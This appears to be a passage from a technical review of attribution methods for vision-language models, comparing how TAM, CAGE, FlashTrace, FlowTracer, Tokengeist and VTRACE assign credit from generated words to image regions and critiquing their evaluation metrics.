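Li and colleagues list the inputs of the models they tested (versions of Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5) in the order image, prompt, answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which also uses TAM, uses the order system instructions, image, user's question. With either order, the raw map for "dog" doesn't depend on the question. If a developer put the question before the image, the map could change with the question, but still not with the answer. The same is true of the model in *Seeing is Understanding* (2025), which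 lets image tokens draw on the prompt but keeps the usual causal rule for the words it generates. An exception would be if the user added a second picture after the assistant's first reply, because that picture's patches can draw on the reply.

In "A brown dog lies on a red sofa. The dog has a blue collar", the raw map for "dog" is identical at both mentions, and it would be the same if the model had never written "dog". The raw map therefore can't show that the first "dog" depends directly on the photograph far more than the second does, and it can't fade as a description gets longer.

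This also explains why TAM needs its exemption. Without it, the map for the first "dog" would be a perfect match for the second. If the first "dog" were the only relevant context token, the scale would be 1 and the subtraction would leave nothing in the second map.

TAM therefore removes similarity between the readouts of two words, which would be there even if the model had written neither. The plate's patches may score well for "fork" because the classifier weights for "fork" and "plate" are similar, or because the patches' vectors carry information about the fork beside the plate. Neither involves copying through the text. The relevance weights do come from text positions, so the refined map depends on what the model has written. But if the refined maps for the two mentions of "dog" differ, the subtraction must have caused the difference, since there were more context maps to subtract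 the second time.

Li and colleagues support their account by reporting that the more related two words were in the text, the smaller the distance between their maps. The correlation was −0.16 for random pairs of words and −0.36 when they paired each word with its most related one. This confirms that related words have similar maps, but it doesn't show that the earlier word affected the later one's map. Related words would also have similar maps if their classifier weights were similar or their objects appeared side by side.

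It is also a problem to treat the raw map as showing what caused a word. *SPD-Faith Bench* describes TAM as showing the direct contribution of image tokens to a word. But the model predicts the word from the last layer's vector at a text position, and no later layer uses the last layer's patch vectors. Changing those patch vectors could therefore alter the heatmap but not the description. The map is better understood as showing which words each patch's vector resembles, and that resemblance may well be related to what the model used.

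### Two overlap scores and what they reward

Li and colleagues judge maps by comparing them with object outlines. They reject tests that alter the image because the text may then change, an objection that fixed-text scoring avoids. For nouns, they use an automatic threshold to divide each map into foreground and background, then divide the area shared by the foreground and the object's outline by the area the two cover together. They call the average Obj-IoU. For function words such as "the" and "and", the score, Func-IoU, is the share of the map that stays below the average threshold for the nouns in the same picture. A completely blank map therefore gets 100%. F1-IoU combines the two scores:

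$$\text{F1-IoU} = \frac{2 \times \text{Obj-IoU} \times \text{Func-IoU}}{\text{Obj-IoU} + \text{Func-IoU}}$$

These are the results for one-sentence captions by Qwen2-VL-2B on 5,000 COCO photographs, in per cent:

| Version | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw map | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| subtraction only | 22.41 | 69.03 | 33.84 |
| filter only | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| both | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |

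On its own, subtraction raises the function-word score by 17 points but the object score by only 1.2, a small gain given that the method was meant to fix object words whose maps show the wrong object. Combined with the filter, subtraction raises the object score more, from 24.82 to 27.37, presumably because the filter can remove some of the noise that subtraction leaves behind.

The combined score prevents a method from winning with blank maps. One attention-based method scored 99.5% on function words but 1.3% on objects, so its combined score (F1-IoU) was 2.5.

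Whether function words should have blank maps is less clear. Blank maps seem right for words like "a" and "the", because blurring the photograph barely changes their probability, yet their raw maps can be brighter than those of objects. Subtraction removes these misleading maps, although measuring how much the word depends on the image would do so more directly. But the list of function words also includes pronouns, and the metric counts a blank map as perfect for them too. In "a woman with her dog", the photograph is the reason for "her" instead of "his", even if the evidence passes through "woman".

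The object score also favors words that the model writes in pieces, because it computes the overlap for each piece and keeps the highest. If the three pieces of a word overlap the object by 10%, 20% and 40%, the word scores 40%. Someone who wants to explain a new photograph has no outline of the object to compare with, so they can't know which piece to pick.

As a causal check, Li and colleagues replaced each object word's map with that of a random earlier token, which they call a placebo test. The object score fell to 6.2%, less than a quarter of its original value. The drop shows that the maps are specific to their words, since a map for "table" seldom covers the fork. But the raw maps, before subtraction, might pass the same test. The test also isn't evidence that the highlighted region caused the word, because it changes neither the picture nor the text.

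TAM improved F1-IoU on all seven models that Li and colleagues tried, by 5.5 to 11.0 points on COCO. One was LLaVA-1.5 7B, whose object score of 27.65% was slightly higher than Qwen2-VL-2B's. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' pointing test, where the peak of TAM's map fell inside the object's outline only about a third as often on LLaVA-1.5 as on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. TAM's insertion score on LLaVA-1.5 was also lower than its deletion score, so ranking the regions in the opposite order would probably have worked better.

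Chen and colleagues blame TAM's reliance on activation maps, which may align with objects in some models and not in others. If that were the cause, overlap on LLaVA-1.5 should have been poor too. A single misplaced peak lowers the pointing score more than the overlap score, and the two groups may have set up the method differently. Until someone runs both tests on the same maps, TAM's results for LLaVA-1.5 deserve little trust.

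### Subtracting the unrelated words instead

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions* (later retitled *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*), agree that interference is a problem but weight the context in the opposite way. They rank the model's 50 most likely tokens at each text position and compare the current word's list with each earlier word's. They measure agreement with rank-biased overlap, $\rho$, which is high when the lists agree, especially near the top. They then weight each earlier word's map by $1 - \rho$.

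They prefer ranks to raw scores because of word pairs like "traffic light". When the model writes "traffic", the logit of "light" may be low even though "light" is still among the top candidates.

If "plate" has an overlap of 0.6 with "fork" and "the" has 0.05, their weights are 0.4 and 0.95. Oddly, the method then subtracts mostly the map for "the" and leaves more of the plate in the map for "fork", whereas TAM was designed to remove the plate. Liang and colleagues argue that related words share real evidence and that the spurious part comes from unrelated words.

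The two papers together allow a useful comparison. All of these versions use Qwen2-VL-2B, COCO captions and the same filter:

| Weight of each earlier word's map | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing subtracted | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| equal | 27.84 | 49.85 | 35.72 |
| attention weights | 27.11 | 54.61 | 36.23 |
| relevance (TAM) | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| lack of agreement (Liang and colleagues) | 27.07 | 91.43 | 41.78 |

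Subtracting earlier words' maps improves results for object words by two or three points, but which words are chosen makes almost no difference. Equal weights do slightly better than TAM's relevance weights, and nearly opposite weights do about as well. Most raw maps probably share a background pattern, which subtracting any average of them removes. If the interference came from related words instead, the choice of words should matter a great deal.

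Nearly all the variation is in the function-word score. The high value in the last row may not come from the weights alone, because Liang and colleagues also add a base map to the context, taken from the vocabulary token with the least total activation over the picture. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, three ways of subtracting again differ by less than half a point in object score, while their function-word scores range from 61% to 85%.

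A single patch may show only a small part of an object, so the second part of their method runs the model on copies of the picture at 50%, 75% and 100% of its original size, resizes the maps to match, and averages them. This step doesn't involve earlier words. It raised the object score from 27.07% to 29.35% and F1-IoU from 41.78% to 44.45%. The 2.3-point gain for object words is larger than the differences between the ways of subtracting in the table, which are under one point. Each size requires a separate run of the model.

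The complete method beat TAM on all seven models on COCO, with F1-IoU between 43.7% and 47.9%, compared with 30.7% to 40.4% for TAM. It also beat TAM on two datasets with longer descriptions. It scored 37.2% against TAM's 30.8% on GranDf, where the requested length was about two sentences, and 44.6% against 41.0% on OpenPSG, where it was about three. TAM's own gain over the raw map on GranDf came almost entirely from function words, since its object score was only 0.8 points higher.

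### Maps for descriptions of paintings

Fanelli and colleagues applied TAM to longer and more varied text. They took the 1,000 most-viewed paintings on the website WikiArt and asked Qwen2-VL-2B to describe the content and style of each in up to 256 tokens. A second language model marked 12,878 phrases and sorted them into five types. They had no outlines for picking the best token, so they averaged the token maps in each phrase.

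They measured how spread out each map was by its entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the activation is in one patch and 1 means it is even across the picture:

| Type of phrase | Entropy | Share of activation in the brightest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| named figures ("Madonna") | 0.949 | 31.2% |
| visible objects ("woman") | 0.953 | 30.3% |
| artist, title or date | 0.960 | 28.2% |
| style ("loose brushwork") | 0.965 | 26.4% |
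| mood ("serene") | 0.968 | 25.9% |

The order is plausible, and it held for phrases of every length, including single tokens. But the differences are small, and even the maps for visible objects are close to evenly spread. A phrase's position could also contribute to the differences, because a model that has to describe "content and style" will often name the objects first, which leaves TAM with many more context maps to subtract when the model reaches the mood. Fanelli and colleagues checked for effects of phrase length and of the individual painting, but those checks don't settle whether position matters.

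Some descriptions named the artist or the title. The artist was correct about 82% of the time and the title about 28%. Neither the spread of a map nor its strength separated correct answers from wrong ones. A title the model made up, such as "The Kiss" for another painting, still produced a map. The one weak signal was the image's share of the total activation over image and text, which averaged 0.93 for correct artists and 0.85 for wrong ones. Comparing each phrase with the rest of the same description removed this difference, so it seems to reflect the painting more than the name.

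They also compared TAM's maps with outlines from SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase names. The average overlap was 23% for visible objects and 19% for named figures. These averages leave out the 35% of objects and 46% of figures for which SAM 3 found nothing. SAM 3 also made mistakes. In Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*, TAM correctly highlighted the Christ Child, while SAM 3 also outlined the two cherubs below.

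### Evidence that belongs to two words

Apart from the clipping and the filter, TAM's subtraction has the same form as a contrastive map:

$$\mathbf{f}_j \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{fork}} - s \sum_k \alpha_k\, \mathbf{f}_j \cdot \mathbf{w}_k = \mathbf{f}_j \cdot \left(\mathbf{w}_{\text{fork}} - s \sum_k \alpha_k \mathbf{w}_k\right)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the share of the weight that context token $k$ receives. The earlier words act as foils, so the refined map shows which patches favour "fork" over the words already in the text. This comparison is reasonable for telling neighbouring objects apart. But an ordinary foil is a word that the model could have written *instead*, and "plate" was not an alternative to "fork". The caption mentions both, and a patch can be good evidence for both.

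If the example description had continued, "The puppy has a blue collar", TAM would treat "dog" as context for "puppy", because the exemption covers only identical tokens. Suppose the raw map for "puppy" is 6 on the animal and 1 on the sofa, and the map for "dog" is 6 on the animal and 0 on the sofa. If "dog" is the only relevant context token, the scale is 1, so subtraction reduces the animal to 0 and leaves the sofa as the brightest region in the map for "puppy". Long descriptions often name the same thing in two ways, but one-sentence captions seldom do, so this error would barely affect the COCO scores.

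The result also depends on word order. "A brown dog lies on a red sofa" and "A red sofa holds a brown dog" have identical raw maps for "dog" and "sofa". Subtraction removes whatever the two maps share from the map for "sofa" in the first sentence and from the map for "dog" in the second. Neither change reflects how the model used the photograph.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge in the later version of their work that the context map may contain useful evidence when two words share part of the image. Subtracting it then weakens the later word's map on the object. If the rest of the map weakens even more, the object still stands out, so the loss matters little for finding it. But the loss can mislead anyone who takes a pale map as a sign that the word has little support in the image.

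A bright map should be read with similar caution. Li and colleagues show the model mistaking land birds on artificial water backgrounds for waterbirds. The refined map highlighted the water, and they conclude that the background caused the mistake. They are probably right, but if the model writes the word in pieces and the first is "water", the map for that piece would highlight the water even if the background hadn't caused the mistake. Replacing the background and checking whether the model still writes "waterbird" would show whether they are right.

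## How can credit be traced through earlier words back to the image?

An earlier word can carry information from the image to a later one. In the example description, the second "dog" may depend on the first, which in turn depends on the photograph. TAM and similar methods treat this link as interference and remove it. Tracing methods instead score how much each token depends on every token before it, then add up the contributions along every route from the image to the word being explained.

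Here is how an attribution method might divide the credit for the two mentions (the numbers are invented):

| | From the dog's region | From the prompt | From the first "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| first "dog" | 0.80 | 0.20 | n/a |
| second "dog" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The region directly receives only 0.05 of the credit for the second "dog". The first "dog" receives 0.85, and 0.80 of the credit for the first "dog" goes to the region, so the region gains another 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, for a total of 0.73. The prompt's share is 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.27, so the two shares add up to 1.

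Traced credit can stay high as the description grows. If a third sentence mentions the dog again, that word might take 0.02 of its credit from the region, 0.08 from the prompt, 0.20 from the first "dog" and 0.70 from the second. The region's traced share is then 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.69, although its direct share has dropped to 0.02. The same calculation traces "inci" in the da Vinci answer back to the painting, because nearly all of its credit goes to "Leon", and the credit for "Leon" goes to the painting.

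### Every route at once

CAGE, the method that Walker and Ewetz built for text-only models, does this calculation for a whole text. It starts from any ordinary attribution method and applies it to each generated token in turn. The result is a table $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the score of the earlier token $j$ for token $i$. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum, which turns the scores into shares:

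$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the weight of every route with one stop, such as the route from the region through the first "dog" to the second. $A^3$ covers the routes with two stops, and so on. Tokens depend only on earlier tokens, so the series ends, and its sum has a closed form in which $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix:

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(\mathbf{I} - A)^{-1}$$

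Each row of the result holds the traced credit for one token. CAGE reports the part that falls on the prompt, which again adds up to 1. To explain a phrase, one adds the rows of its tokens.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, comparing five attribution methods with and without tracing. They scored sentences instead of tokens. In the deletion test, they removed prompt sentences in order of attribution and tracked the probability of the original output. Tracing improved the score in all 120 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.184 against 0.185). The gains averaged 16% on mathematical word problems and 11% on the other two tasks. For example, when Qwen 3 8B answered multi-step questions about long passages, tracing lowered the score of a simple perturbation method from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better).

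Another test used word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. It measured how many of the necessary sentences received between half and one and a half times their average share of the credit. Tracing did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. This measure favors evenly spread credit, and adding up routes tends to spread credit, so the deletion results are better evidence.

### Shorter traces, flows and conversations

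CAGE needs a separate attribution for every generated token, which takes a long time when a model reasons at length. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a faster method, FlashTrace, in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. They first measured how credit was distributed when Qwen3 8B had to find several facts scattered through a long text. When the model reasoned before answering, its reasoning tokens received from about 80% to over 90% of the credit for the answer, and their share grew as the reasoning got longer. The share of the key input tokens that ranked in the top tenth dropped from 26% to below 10%. Credit to the original text faded in the same way that credit to the photograph fades in image descriptions.

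FlashTrace attributes the answer once, uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for a new target made up of those tokens, attributes that target, and repeats this for a small number of hops. In the dog example, the first hop gives 0.85 to the first "dog", and the second hop distributes that 0.85 between the region and the prompt. The method is fast because it handles a whole span as one target. In an attention head, token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$ to position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $\mathbf{v}_j$ doesn't depend on $i$. For a span $S$,

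$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j = \mathbf{v}_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

so the method needs to compute $\mathbf{v}_j$ only once, however long the span. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times over earlier methods, and even a single hop through the reasoning made the attributions more faithful.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, use attention weights $W$, averaged over the middle third of the layers, as the links between tokens. Their method, FlowTracer, first computes $h(i)$, the total weight of all routes from token $i$ to the answer. It then rescales each link so that a token sends on exactly as much as it receives, and only along routes that reach the answer:

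$$W'_{ik} = W_{ik}\,\frac{h(k)}{h(i)}$$

With the weights from the dog example and the second "dog" as the answer, $h$ is 1 for the second "dog", 0.85 for the first and 0.73 for the region. The region therefore sends 0.80 × 0.85 / 0.73 = 93% of its flow through the first "dog" and 7% directly. These shares help identify which words carried the evidence, but they are less useful for ranking the inputs, because FlowTracer starts every question token with the same amount of flow.

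Dong and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the text could change. On school mathematics problems, they stopped a fifth of the tokens from passing information forward and had Qwen3-4B-Base write its answer again. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5% with random tokens, and 14.9% with the tokens with the least flow. So the flow scores predict which written tokens affect the answer, at least in arithmetic.

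In FlowTracer, the tokens with the most flow were typically punctuation, line breaks, variable names and operators, while nouns and verbs tended to have little. This would make it awkward to use on image descriptions, where people mostly ask about the nouns. FlowTracer also needs a clearly marked answer at the end of the text, and Dong and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces whole turns of a conversation instead of tokens. In its example, an airline's assistant promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the previous turn, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The promise came from the customer's health reason and a booking record, which the assistant had found with a user ID from the third turn. The paper calls this loss of the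 original source "provenance collapse".

Tokengeist picks the three earlier turns with the highest scores and repeats the attribution on each, for up to eight steps or until it reaches something the user or the system supplied. When it reaches a tool's result, it follows a fixed link to the turn that called the tool. On a benchmark of 685 conversations with four open-weight models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

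The text-only results are weaker evidence of what the models used. Language models produced the reference answers for this benchmark, and Tang and colleagues note that their scores measure agreement with those answers, not with the model's internal causes. A version of Tokengeist that used only similarity of meaning between turns, and nothing from the model, raised the share of sources found from 39.8% to 76.5% on the larger of the two datasets. Much of the gain therefore comes from following a chain of related text, which a careful reader could also do.

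### Carrying the trace into the picture

VTRACE, which *Tracing the Evidence* introduced in September 2026, applies the sum over routes to models that read images. It runs the model once over the image, the prompt and the finished response, then keeps the response fixed.

In each layer, attention updates the vector at a position by adding contributions from earlier positions. VTRACE scores a source token by how far its contribution points in the same direction as the whole update:

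$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\left[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)} \left\langle \tilde{\mathbf{f}}_i^{(\ell,h)}, \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \right\rangle\right]_+}{\lVert \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

Here $i$ is the source and $j$ is the later token that receives from it, the reverse of CAGE's index order. $\alpha$ is the attention weight in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, $\Delta_j$ is the update, $L$ is the number of layers, and the bracket with a plus sign turns negative values into zero. The vector $\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_i$ is the source's contribution after centring. VTRACE centres each image token's contribution by subtracting the average over all image tokens, and does the same for prompt tokens using their own average. For example, if three equally attended patches contribute 5, 4 and 3 in the direction of the update, centring leaves 1, 0 and −1, and only the first patch keeps a positive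 weight.

Centring highlights how patches differ but removes whatever they share. So if every part of a picture supports the word "indoors" equally, all the direct weights for that word shrink towards zero.

VTRACE then divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\widehat{W}$ and adds up the routes:

$$R = \gamma\widehat{W} + \gamma^2\widehat{W}^2 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma\widehat{W})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

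A discount $\gamma$ below 1 would make long routes count for less, but VTRACE applies no discount by default ($\gamma = 1$) because that worked best in the tests. At that setting, the formula is the same as CAGE's, because $A(\mathbf{I} - A)^{-1}$ equals $(\mathbf{I} - A)^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$. The methods still differ in scale, since CAGE's weights are shares that add up to 1 for each word and VTRACE's are not.

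Adding up all the routes can give early tokens a great deal of credit simply because more routes start from them. If every link had the same weight $w$, the total weight of the routes between two tokens with $m$ others between them would be $w(1+w)^m$. With $w = 0.01$ and 500 tokens in between, that is about 145 times the direct weight.

The score that VTRACE gives each token corrects for this. It multiplies the routes that leave token $r$ for the chosen words by the routes that arrive at $r$ from earlier tokens:

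$$u_r = (1 + \text{In}_r) \times \text{Out}_r$$

With equal weights, the growth in one factor exactly cancels the decline in the other, so every earlier token gets the same score. However, the correction also gives a patch credit for evidence that only passes through it. If the vector at a patch of bare wall contains information from the dog beside it, the wall may get a high score.

The last step makes image and prompt scores comparable. VTRACE replaces the image tokens, the prompt tokens, or both with padding and measures how far the log-probability of the fixed response falls. Call these drops $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$. A two-player Shapley value then divides the joint drop between image and text:

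$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T), \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_T + D_{IT} - D_I)$$

If the drops are 3 for the image, 2 for the prompt and 9 for both, the image gets (3 + 9 − 2)/2 = 5 and the text gets (2 + 9 − 3)/2 = 4. VTRACE multiplies all the image scores by one factor so that the ratio of their total to the text's total is 5 to 4. The scaling doesn't change the order of the patches, so it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a heatmap of the picture.

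### The officer's cap and six benchmarks

In the paper's main example, the evidence is an officer's cap in a picture divided into 176 patches. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th. Following only the strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd, because the cap also influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

Following only the strongest route back to the image can miss a region that also contributed. In the sentence "so it is probably someone's pet", suppose that "pet" gets 0.4 of its credit from the earlier word "collar" and 0.3 from "sofa", and that each of those words got 0.7 of its credit from its own image region. The strongest route leads to the collar, with 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and misses the sofa, with 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

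The cap is one example selected for the paper, so the benchmarks matter more. They compare VTRACE with seven other methods, including FlashTrace and FlowTracer, using Qwen3-VL-8B on six sets of visual questions. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better), when only image patches change. The last column gives the best score from any of the seven other methods.

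| Benchmark | VTRACE | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.600 / 0.352 | 0.563 / 0.384 |
| MathVista | 0.662 / 0.311 | 0.600 / 0.354 |
| MMMU | 0.665 / 0.379 | 0.627 / 0.417 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.645 / 0.378 | 0.604 / 0.413 |
| MathVerse | 0.684 / 0.296 | 0.644 / 0.341 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.557 / 0.309 | 0.531 / 0.324 |

VTRACE has the best score in every comparison in this table. It also leads when correct and incorrect answers are scored separately, though its insertion lead is smaller for incorrect answers (0.033) than for correct ones (0.054). It almost always leads on other models too, but with InternVL3.5-8B on VisualPuzzles, attention rollout, an older method that multiplies attention weights through the layers, had a slightly better insertion score (0.622 against 0.617).

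Tracing doesn't guarantee a good map, either. On MMStar, FlowTracer scored only 0.532 for insertion, below the 0.563 of AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through the layers but doesn't trace one generated word to the next. How a method scores individual links seems to matter as much as whether it adds up the routes.

Within VTRACE, though, adding up the routes accounts for most of the benefit:

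| Version | Image patches only | Image and prompt together |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.631 / 0.327 | 0.610 / 0.187 |
| without centring | 0.625 / 0.340 | 0.599 / 0.200 |
| direct links only | 0.578 / 0.362 | 0.470 / 0.273 |
| without calibration | 0.631 / 0.327 | 0.602 / 0.200 |

Including indirect routes through earlier tokens moves the credit much further back. With direct links only, 22% of a generated token's credit falls on the token immediately before it and 58% on the preceding 20. With all routes, the immediate predecessor keeps 5%, and 75% goes to tokens more than 20 positions back. The image's share of the credit for the answer rises from 0.7% with direct links to 1.6% with routes of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all of them. Some of this rise comes from the image's early position and would occur even if the image were irrelevant. The evidence that the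 additional credit lands on patches the model uses comes from the deletion and insertion scores.

VTRACE is also practical for long texts because it uses the same matrix for every word. Attributing all the generated tokens instead of one span raised the typical time only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds, so making a separate map for each noun in a description would take almost no extra time.

### What the weight of a route means

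A route's weight is calculated by multiplying scores, without changing the picture, so it can overstate an image region's effect on a word even when every score is right. In "The dog has a blue collar", the verb is "has" rather than "have" because "dog" is singular, so a good deal of the credit for "has" should go to "dog". Tracing passes that credit on to the animal's region. But the evidence in that region explains why the model wrote "dog" rather than "cat", and "has" would follow either word. The route therefore gets a high weight, even though replacing the dog with a cat in the photograph would leave the verb unchanged.

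One of Walker and Ewetz's examples has the same ambiguity. A model repeated three facts from a list, and CAGE explained the last two. CAGE also gave credit to the source of the first fact, which Walker and Ewetz take as a sign that the model keeps track of what it has already used. That may be right, but any dependence on the first repeated fact, even on its punctuation, would send credit to the same source.

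Turning scores into shares also discards their size. Suppose that removing the region lowers a word's log-probability by 0.02, removing an earlier word lowers it by 0.03, and removing the prompt lowers it by 0.01. CAGE converts these drops to shares of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and it would produce the same shares if the drops were a hundred times larger. It therefore distributes as much credit for "on" as for "blue". Rescaling the heatmap causes the same problem, but here the problem also carries over to every later word.

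The researchers mostly accept these limits. Pan and colleagues describe their scores as showing how much of a token's internal representation reaches the target, not as a direct causal effect. Dong and colleagues do not claim that attention fully explains a model's reasoning. Both teams then rely on interventions to show that the scores are useful.

Adding up routes also treats influence as linear, so halving the support from an earlier word always halves the credit passed on. It can't represent cases where either of two sources would be enough to produce a word. Walker and Ewetz reply that they aren't trying to reproduce the model's internal calculation, and that many established explanation methods make the same simplification.

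They give a more specific reason for dropping negative scores. If negative scores are multiplied, signs can flip at every stop, and contributions may cancel out or grow without limit. They tested this with Qwen 3 8B on questions about long passages. With a perturbation method as the base, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.186 with both rules in place, 0.212 when the rows no longer had to add up to 1, and 0.214 when negative scores were also allowed. With a base method that uses attention and gradients, the scores were 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354. They conclude that relaxing either rule consistently makes the results worse, but with the second method the differences are tiny, and dropping the row rule helped slightly.

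DeltaTrace, by Liang and colleagues, keeps negative influence without this instability because its signed shares always add up to the measured total. On chains of variable assignments, it found an average of 87.8% of the relevant text with Qwen3-8B, compared with 76.6% for FlashTrace. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, its deletion scores were better than FlashTrace's on nine of 13 tasks and worse on the other four. So the instability seems to come from multiplying unscaled scores rather than from negative influence itself.

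For images, the loss of negative evidence would be hard to notice in VTRACE's results, because its tests don't let the deletion curve rise or the insertion curve fall. If blurring a misleading cushion made the response more probable, the deletion curve would stay flat, so a map that ignored evidence against a word would score only slightly worse.

### Why the tests cannot confirm the indirect route

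VTRACE's tests blur patches of the image and rescore the original response without changing its words. They therefore don't directly measure the image's indirect effect on a late word, which comes through changes in the earlier words.

In a map for the second "dog" alone, tracing gives the animal's region 0.73 of the credit. This fits the large total effect in the earlier example, where hiding the dog and rewriting the text lowered the word's probability by about 0.80. But with the text fixed, hiding the dog lowered it only from 0.95 to 0.93, so a deletion test on this word would show little effect from removing the top-ranked region. The test could even give a higher score to a map that ranks the animal lower, although that map would explain less well why the description mentions a dog again.

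The main tests avoid this conflict because they target the complete response, which includes the first "dog". A high score shows that VTRACE finds regions that matter somewhere in the response, but it doesn't show that VTRACE has assigned them to the right later words.

Adding up routes helps even though the words are fixed, partly because, as Liang and colleagues point out, the internal representations of the response tokens can still change when the input does. Blurring the cap can therefore alter the vector at "badge", and through it the probability of the answer, while "badge" itself stays in the text. Routes also run from one image token to another and through the words of the prompt, which carry a good deal of visual content in these models. The version with only direct links removes all of these routes together, so the drop from 0.631 to 0.578 doesn't measure how much of the gain comes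 from words the model wrote.

A direct test would have to let the earlier words change. One could hide the image region that a traced map ranks highest for the second "dog", sample new descriptions, and measure the total effect. Repeating this with the region that a direct map ranks highest would show which map predicts that effect better. FlowTracer's masking experiment is the closest to this test, but it blocks written tokens instead of image regions and checks one numerical answer.

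The six benchmarks are also an easier setting for tracing than a description. The model was prompted to reason step by step and finish with a final answer, so most of the text leads towards one conclusion. In a description, many late words introduce something new. The word "lamp" in the last sentence may need only a direct link to the lamp in the image, in which case tracing through earlier words can only add credit for unrelated objects.

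The paper suggests that VTRACE can also have trouble in the opposite case, missing image regions that matter but are not clearly reflected in the written reasoning. For four MMStar questions, the paper compared each method's top fifth of patches with the importance measured by blurring each patch in turn. VTRACE captured more of the measured importance than the other methods on two questions, tied on one and came slightly behind on the last, which used a picture of a snooker player. In the dog example, snow on the window sill might lead the model to call the room "cosy" without mentioning snow. No earlier word would then carry that evidence, so a traced map could show it only through the direct link.
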